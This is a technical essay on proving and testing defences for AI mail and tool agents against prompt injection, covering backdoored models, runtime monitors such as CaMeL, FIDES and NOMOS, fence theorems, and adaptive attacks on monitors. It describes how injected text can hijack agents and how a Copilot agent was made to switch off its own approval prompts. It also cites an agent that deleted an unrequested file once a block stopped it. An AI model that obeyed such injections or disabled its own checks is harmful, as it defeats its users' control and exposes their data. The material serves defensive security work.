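The first construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that checks the input for a valid signature. If it finds one, the classifier gives the output the trainer wants, and otherwise the classifier behaves normally. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor, which cryptographers assume is infeasible. The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone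 who has the weights and the training data. It works for certain learning methods that use randomly chosen features, and the trainer plants the backdoor by tampering with the random choices.

A mail assistant with a backdoor similar to the first construction would answer mail normally until the dishonest trainer sent it an email with a valid signature. No realistic number of test emails would reveal the backdoor. An auditor who doesn't trust the developer therefore can't rule out a backdoor by testing alone, and the second construction suggests that inspecting the weights may not rule one out either.

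But the theorem shows only that a dishonest trainer could plant such a backdoor, not that any developer has. An honest trainer's model need not contain one, and nobody could use it without the key anyway. The second construction also applies only to particular learning methods, not to language models in general. The result therefore matters most to operators who use a model from an unknown source. They may also be wrong to call the model well-aligned, since a model that behaves well on every ordinary input might still misbehave when it receives the signal.

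### The National Cyber Security Centre's position

In December 2025, David C argued for the UK National Cyber Security Centre that it is very possible developers will never fully mitigate prompt injection in the way they can SQL injection, because language models have no equivalent of parameterised queries. These queries ensure that a database never treats a user's input as an instruction. Training a language model to rank instructions above data, or marking which text is data, only adds a distinction that the technology itself lacks.

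This is a carefully worded engineering judgement, not a theorem. Without a built-in distinction between instructions and data, nothing guarantees that a model will separate them, but it might still learn to do so very reliably. The probe results suggest that models learn at least part of the distinction. But Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break most of the defences they tested. Their results support the Centre's position more than any of the three theorems does, because they come from attacks on actual models.

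Some later comments are more hopeful. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes Pete Luban of the security company AttackIQ, who took the warning seriously but thought developers could still learn from how they dealt with SQL injection. The Decoder went further with a headline that Opus 5 may have solved prompt injection in the browser, but the test behind that claim relied on safeguards outside the model.

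David C advises buyers to be wary of claims that a product can "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how they reduce it. He adds that if a system's security can't tolerate the remaining risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. The operator of the mail assistant would therefore have to assess how much harm a successful injection could do, even if the model had passed every available test.

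## What can be proved about the software around the model

No current test or proof can establish that the mail assistant's model ignores every injection. The operator can instead assume that the model may obey anything it reads, and try to prove that the surrounding software still blocks the harm. The proof depends on the runtime monitor, which allows or denies each tool call and each read.

The proof is almost trivial for a simple rule. Suppose the monitor checks every recipient against a fixed list and blocks mail to any other address. Then no injection can make the assistant send mail anywhere else, as long as every call passes through the monitor and nobody can change the list. This holds however large the model is or however persuasive the email was. The hard part is finding a rule that stops the harm and still lets the assistant work, and checking that those two conditions hold.

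### How CaMeL, FIDES and NOMOS decide on a call

CaMeL, a design from 2025, separates planning from untrusted data. One model sees only the user's request and writes a short program of tool calls, which an interpreter runs. When a step depends on what an email says, a second model without any tools reads the email and returns a value, such as a date, in a fixed format. The interpreter tags each value with where it came from and who may see it, and checks the tags before each tool call. An email to the mail assistant therefore can't add a step, because the first model writes the program before anything opens the email. If a reply to a stranger contained text from the confidential correspondence, the tags would show that the stranger may not see it.

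*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports CaMeL's best-known result. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no injection succeeded within its threat model. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. The drop in completed tasks varies a lot between models, from 3 to 32 percentage points across the six configurations in CaMeL's main evaluation, according to *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026).

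*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system developed at Microsoft that keeps the ordinary loop in which the model picks each tool call. FIDES labels all data by trust and by secrecy. Combined data gets the lowest trust and the highest secrecy of its parts, so once the model has read a stranger's email, the whole conversation counts as untrusted. A policy can then refuse consequential calls, such as sending mail to an outside address.

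On its own, this rule would block a lot of legitimate work, so FIDES can keep untrusted text in a variable that the model passes between tools without reading. If the model needs a fact from the text, a second model without tools extracts it in a fixed format. The policy can treat a yes-or-no answer more leniently than free text, because a yes or no can't contain an attacker's instruction.

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every injection in AgentDojo. Every design that Costa and colleagues tested without policy checks was vulnerable to some attacks. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent on GPT-4o and 16% more on o1. Its added components reduced the number of completed tasks by 6.3% when the checks were off.

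CaMeL and FIDES both need somebody to write the policies. NOMOS, from October 2026, produces them from a written document, such as a bank's rules for its staff:

1. A language model translates each clause into candidate rules, choosing the conditions from a fixed list. It does this five times.
2. A program checks each candidate against the list of tools and their arguments, and repairs or rejects those that could not work.
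3. The program keeps the rules that appear in most of the five translations.
4. At run time, a gate applies these rules to each tool call without consulting a model.

The gate takes its facts only from the fields of real tool results and the user's own messages, never from the agent's claims. An agent that believes a forged approval therefore can't pass that mistake on to the gate.

Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of AgentDojo's four sets of tasks and tested the resulting gates with a 26-billion-parameter open model. They measured how many tasks were completed in runs without an attack.

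| Tasks | Attacks that succeeded, without → with the gate | Tasks completed, without → with the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Slack (office chat) | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Workspace (mail, calendar, files) | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |

The gate left the Slack agent unable to complete most of its tasks. With an earlier version of the Slack rules, the agent completed 57.1% of its tasks, but attacks took effect in 15 of 105 cases. After the program repaired one rule so that it covered every target the user had not named, no attack took effect, but the agent completed only 14.3% of its tasks. Many of the tasks involve people and channels that the agent learns about by reading. The mail assistant's task is similar, because the user who types "answer today's meeting requests" names no recipients.

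### The summariser and the fence

These results come from attacks on a benchmark. To get a result that covers every possible email, Dongol analyses a simpler monitor that withdraws tools once the agent has read untrusted content. He calls this withdrawal a fence.

In his example, Alice asks her agent to summarise an email. The plan has three steps:

1. read her account number from a trusted source;
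2. read the email; and
3. write the summary and show it to her.

The agent also has a web-page-fetching tool that the plan doesn't use. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's site, with the account number in the web address. If the model obeys after step 2, the attacker's server receives the number.

This violates relative security because the reference agent has no matching leak. In two runs with the same email but different account numbers, the attacker receives a different web address each time. The reference agent never obeys the email, so it fetches nothing in either run.

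Now let *C* be the set of tools the agent may use, and *R* the set of tools behind the fence. The monitor follows two rules:

- allow a call to tool *t* only if *t* is in *C*; and
- when the agent reads untrusted content, remove every tool in *R* from *C*.

For the summariser, *R* contains only the web-fetching tool. The agent reads the account number and then the email, at which point the monitor withdraws the tool. The model may still call the tool to fetch the attacker's page, but the monitor blocks the call. The attacker receives nothing, and Alice gets her summary.

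The fence theorem generalises this. Suppose that

1. *R* contains every tool that an injected instruction can call;
2. nothing puts a tool in *R* back into *C* after the first untrusted read;
3. each injection makes the model request a single call; and
4. the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance.

Then the agent is relatively secure, no matter what it plans or which texts its model treats as instructions. This holds against an attacker who sees the contents and order of the messages they receive, but not the timing. For an agent that runs forever, Dongol adds that the model can't keep obeying injections indefinitely.

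The proof compares each run of the real agent with a run of the reference agent on the same inputs. Before the first untrusted read, the real agent has no injected instructions to obey, so the two agents act identically. Afterwards, the real agent may request extra calls, but the monitor denies all of them. A denied call changes neither the agent's memory nor the monitor's state, so the reference agent can wait while the real agent makes one. The two agents send the same messages, so the attacker can't learn more from one than from the other.

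Dongol later extended the theorem to relative integrity and relative robustness. If *R* also contains the payment and deletion tools, the fence stops unrequested payments and deletions as well as leaks.

The fence leaves no gap only if the agent gives up the sending tool at or before its first untrusted read. If the agent reads the email, then the secret, and only then gives up the tool, an injection in the email can make it send the secret first. Giving up the tool between the two reads is also too late, because the agent may already hold private data from an earlier session.

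### How realistic the conditions are

Condition 3 excludes injections that change what the agent remembers. For example, hidden text could make the model overwrite a draft that the plan will send later. The agent would then leak data through a planned message, and the fence would have no extra call to block. Dongol shows that if a sandbox discards whatever an injection writes, a fence still works even when the injection runs a whole series of steps.

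Real models probably don't satisfy condition 4, because what they do next often depends on what they have read and on whether the last call worked. In one of the workspace tests, the NOMOS gate blocked the agent from deleting a file the user wanted deleted, and the agent then deleted a different file that nobody had mentioned deleting. Dongol leaves for future work the case of models that react to secrets or refusals. A fence that denies every dangerous call would probably still stop most of the harm such models could do, but the theorem doesn't prove this.

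Condition 2 is awkward for an agent that handles one email after another. If the monitor returns the tools for the second email while the first is still in the model's context, the model can then use them to follow instructions in the first. Dongol's remedy is to return the tools only when the agent starts a new session with an empty context.

The theorem also rests on seven assumptions about the running system, which the auditor has to check in the code and the configuration.

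| Assumption | What to check in the mail assistant |
|---|---|
| Trusted execution | An ordinary program runs the plan, and the model can't skip or change a step |
| Complete mediation | Every tool call and every read of outside content goes through the monitor, including calls made in parallel |
| Mediated reads | The text of an email reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the read |
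| Silent denials | A refused call sends the attacker no error message or other sign |
| Limited observation | Displaying an answer to the user causes nothing the attacker can see, such as the image request in EchoLeak |
| Fresh sessions | A new session clears everything the model retained from untrusted content, including saved notes |
| Trusted channels | The attacker can't write to any source that the plan treats as trusted |

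The mail assistant as described so far fails the last check. Its plan treats the calendar as a trusted source, but strangers can send calendar invitations, and the text of an invitation may contain an injection. The operator would have to treat invitations as untrusted content or let the plan read only appointment times. An assistant that keeps notes from earlier runs may also fail the check that each session starts fresh.

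### An agent that switched off its own approval prompts

CVE-2025-53773 is a flaw in the agent mode of GitHub Copilot, a programming assistant. The agent had to ask the user before running a terminal command, but it could write files in the user's project without asking, including a settings file where a single entry turned off all confirmation prompts. An attacker could put instructions in a source file comment for the agent to change this entry and then run a command. The published demonstration only opened a calculator, but the same method would have worked for a harmful program.

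In Dongol's model of the attack, every call went through the monitor, so complete mediation held. The monitor failed because an allowed call changed its rules. After an untrusted read, the agent regained a tool it was not supposed to have, which violates condition 2.

Dongol proves that either of two repairs works in his model. The first is a fence that stops the agent from writing to the settings file after the first untrusted read. The fence must also turn off automatic approval, in case the plan turned it on earlier. Withdrawing only the permission to run commands would not help, because the agent could restore it by editing the file. The second repair is to keep the settings permanently out of the agent's reach. Microsoft's editor VS Code has since moved toward this. From version 1.104, the user has to turn on automatic approval of terminal commands in the chat view, and the agent asks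 before it edits the project's settings files.

The auditor should therefore look for every call that can change something the monitor reads. Suppose the monitor lets the mail assistant send mail only to the user's contacts, but the assistant can also save new contacts. An attacker could send an email that gives their own address as the facilitator's new one. If the assistant saved that address, the monitor would then allow mail to the attacker.

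### An assistant that must send after reading

The mail assistant has to read a meeting request before it can answer it. If the monitor withdraws the sending tool as soon as the assistant reads its first email, the assistant will be relatively secure but unable to reply to anything.

A partial restriction still helps. The plan can have the assistant read the calendar first, and the monitor can withdraw the tools for searching mail, opening files and forwarding as soon as the assistant opens the first email. The hidden instruction in the vendor's email then fails at the search for "confidential", so there is nothing to forward. The theorem no longer applies, because an injection can still trigger the reply tool. But the attacker can obtain only what the assistant already holds, which is the calendar, the day's other emails and any saved notes.

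The assistant could instead use Dongol's fresh sessions. It reads one email without the sending tool and drafts a reply. It then starts a new session without the email in the model's context, gets the tool back and sends the draft. An instruction in the email can no longer trigger an extra message. However, condition 3 of the theorem assumes that the injection hasn't altered the draft, and a model that follows injected instructions could easily write the wrong thing into it. The operator could reduce this risk by letting the model decide only whether the email is a meeting request and having ordinary code fill in the free slots and the address.

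### Approving a tool and approving a message

The operator can also ask the user before anything goes out. What the user approves makes a large difference.

Suppose the user approves a reply, and the monitor records this as permission to use the sending tool once. An email contains an instruction to send the user's private data to an attacker. If the model obeys after the approval but before sending the reply, the monitor allows the call because it uses the permitted tool, and the attacker receives the data. That call also uses up the permission, so the monitor blocks the reply the user approved.

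If the monitor instead records the exact recipient and text, it denies any message that differs from the approved one. Dongol proves that this version is relatively secure for every injection that uses the sending tool, as long as the model doesn't obey forever and the attacker can't measure timing. An attacker who can measure timing may learn whether the private data is identical to the approved reply, which will rarely matter for ordinary mail.

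Approving the exact message therefore protects the user from messages they never saw, but it does nothing about a bad message that they did see and approve. Dongol treats the approved reply as trusted input. In practice, the assistant usually writes the draft after reading the stranger's email, so the user has to notice anything the email changed. For a meeting reply, they would have to check:

- the full address, since the displayed name may belong to a colleague and the address to the attacker;
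- the attachments and any links; and
- whether the proposed time is really free, and whether the text reveals more than that.

The last check is the hardest because a draft that offers Wednesday instead of Tuesday looks normal. The user can catch the error only by opening the calendar, which is much of the work the assistant was supposed to save. The approval screen also has to show everything the monitor will send, including text that an email program would hide.

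Users review approval requests less carefully the more often they get them. Costa and colleagues warn that frequent prompts lead to this confirmation fatigue and let attackers deceive the user instead of the model. A user who approves four replies a day may read each one. If there are forty, an auditor should probably assume that the user approves anything that looks routine, and should test this with real users before counting approval as a safeguard.

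### Policies that are wrong

A proof that the monitor enforces a policy does little good if the policy is bad. Yu and colleagues measured how often a language model produces unusable rules from a written policy. When they skipped the checks on one set of candidates, 8 of the 14 rules for an airline and 3 of the 5 rules for a shop could not work at all. The shop's policy said to authenticate each customer first. The model's rule blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication, so no conversation could have got past its first step.

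Mechanical checks catch errors of this kind, but they miss a rule that runs correctly and expresses the wrong policy. A telephone company's policy told staff to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request, but the resulting rule forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found the mistake by applying the rule to logs of an unprotected agent, where it would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful runs. The operator of the mail assistant could test a new rule on old logs in the same way.

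Replaying old logs of ordinary work is much less likely to expose a rule that is too weak. One clause in the travel policy allowed a calendar event only if the user had requested that event, but the compiled rule checked only that the user had requested some change. In one test, the user had asked the agent to send an email, so the gate let an injection add a hotel booking to the calendar.

A correctly enforced policy can still allow harm. In the banking tests, the gate permitted payments to anyone in the account's transaction history. It refused every payment to the attacker's account, so the attack success rate was zero. But in 8 of 288 attacked runs, the agent made an injected payment to somebody the user had paid before. With a different model, Llama-3.3-70B, this happened in 11 of 140 runs and moved $41,250 in simulated money. The benchmark didn't count these payments as successful attacks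 because the money didn't go to the attacker, but a real user would still have lost it.

Dongol's analysis of a similar AgentDojo task identifies the same gap. He proves that restricting payments to a list of known payees stops every injection that pays an unlisted account, but not one that pays a listed biller a second time. Similarly, a rule that lets the mail assistant reply only to people who sent a meeting request doesn't stop an injection that makes it send one of those people an unwanted reply.

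### Allowed calls with corrupted values

CaMeL's planned tool calls need values from untrusted emails, and the model that extracts those values may follow an attacker's instructions. It has no tools, but it can return a false value. If an attacker hides text in an email directing replies to another address, the model may return that address, and the plan will use it.

Tags help if the policy blocks sending private data to an address that came from a stranger. Dongol examines a strict policy of this kind and finds it secure no matter what the extracting model does. But the monitor also blocks the honest reply containing the user's calendar. Someone would again have to write a release policy to let the assistant answer meeting requests.

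Information can also escape without any tagged value leaving the system. Suppose the plan sends "yes" if the extracting model gives one answer and "no" if it gives another. Neither word is private, so both pass a check on where the data came from. But if an injection makes the answer depend on the user's private notes, the reply reveals something about them. Each reply carries only one bit, but an attacker can send many emails. CaMeL has a stricter mode, meant to close this channel, that also tags values according to the decisions that led to them, but Dongol has not yet analysed that mode. Narisetty and colleagues note that CaMeL's developers demonstrated two working leaks of this general kind in their own system.

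In many cases, a better remedy is to take the decision away from the model. Dongol replayed recorded attacks from Tensor Trust, a game in which language models guard accounts and are supposed to let in only players who enter a secret code. One 18-character input had opened 43 accounts, which used 36 different codes. When an ordinary program compared the input with the secret code instead, the attack failed on all 43 accounts and the correct codes still worked. The mail assistant's software could likewise check a reply address against the user's contacts, and ask the user when the two differ. This doesn't help with a stranger's first meeting request, because there is no saved address to compare.

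These designs do little to stop text that misleads the user directly. An injection can make the assistant falsely report that a meeting has been cancelled without any tool call, and CaMeL's stated goals explicitly exclude preventing such attacks.

### Tasks that no plan can foresee

The fence theorem, like relative security, covers only agents with a fixed plan. FIDES and NOMOS are both designed for agents in which the model chooses each call as it goes. For these agents, the auditor can still prove simpler claims, such as that the agent never sends mail to unlisted addresses. But these claims are about particular calls, and someone has to argue separately that the forbidden calls include all the harmful ones.

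CaMeL's results on AgentDojo may overstate how many tasks suit a fixed plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) points out that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. A defence that holds the agent to its first plan can therefore score well on AgentDojo for both security and usefulness.

Their own benchmark contains 60 tasks in online shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task requires the agent to replan and includes at least one helpful instruction from a third party, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. The average task takes 7.1 steps, about twice as many as in AgentDojo. Li and colleagues tested ten defences and found that almost all of them either let too many attacks through or blocked too much legitimate work. Defences that depend on an initial plan, including CaMeL, lost much of their usefulness.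 *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence, reports that CaMeL completed none of the benchmark's tasks in any setting.

If so, CaMeL was no more useful on these tasks than a monitor that denies every call, and its 77% on AgentDojo is a poor guide to how well it handles requests such as "do what the checklist in this file says". Li and colleagues used one standard injection text by default, so their results are better evidence of how much work the defences allow than of how well those defences would resist a determined attacker.

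### Attacks aimed at the monitor

In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues reviewed CaMeL, FIDES and five similar systems. They found that most of the reported security results came from tests against attacks written before the defences existed. Some developers had attacked their own systems, but nobody had run a standard, independent evaluation with attackers who knew each defence and could adapt to it. Defences that rely on the model or on detectors had also looked strong against fixed attacks, and most failed once attackers adapted.

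The comparison may be unfair to monitors. An attacker who faces a detector only needs a wording it misses, while one who faces a fixed list of recipients has to do the harm with calls the list allows or find a way around the monitor. Narisetty and colleagues think the second task may well be harder, but say the evidence so far doesn't establish it.

They made a small start with Progent, a monitor that enforces rules on the agent. A language model writes these rules for each request and updates them as the agent works. Their attack targeted that model and presented the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised. The results below are from three sets of AgentDojo tasks, with a small open model as the agent.

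| Condition | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25.8% | 45.2% |
| Progent, standard attack | 4.2% | 27.1% |
| Progent, adaptive attack | 2.6% | 25.8% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the standard one, probably because the softer wording was also less likely to persuade the agent. The result is therefore weak evidence for Progent. The attack was a single handwritten template, and the agent was a 7-billion-parameter model. The study has not been peer-reviewed, and it comes from LaunchSafe, a company that builds security tools on the same principle.

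Yu and colleagues report an adaptive test of NOMOS on the banking tasks. Attacks reached their goal in none of the 144 runs with the gate, compared with 34.7% of runs without it. However, 7 of the runs with the gate again ended with an injected payment to someone in the transaction history. The developers of NOMOS ran this test, so it isn't independent either.

If a monitor's proof is correct and its assumptions hold, searching for a better wording for the injection is wasted effort, so an adaptive test should attack the assumptions. Narisetty and colleagues suggest trying to get untrusted text labelled as trusted, deceiving the person who approves calls, and looking for side channels. They report that the deployed form of FIDES treats data as trusted if a developer forgets to label it, so labels deserve particular attention.

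The auditor can also save a great deal of work by testing the monitor without the model, which removes the need to write persuasive emails. Since the proof allows the model to obey anything, the auditor can replace it with a small program that directly requests harmful calls, such as forwarding the confidential mail, adding a contact, replying to the wrong address, or editing the monitor's settings. If one of these calls takes effect, the monitor has a gap that some injection might exploit.
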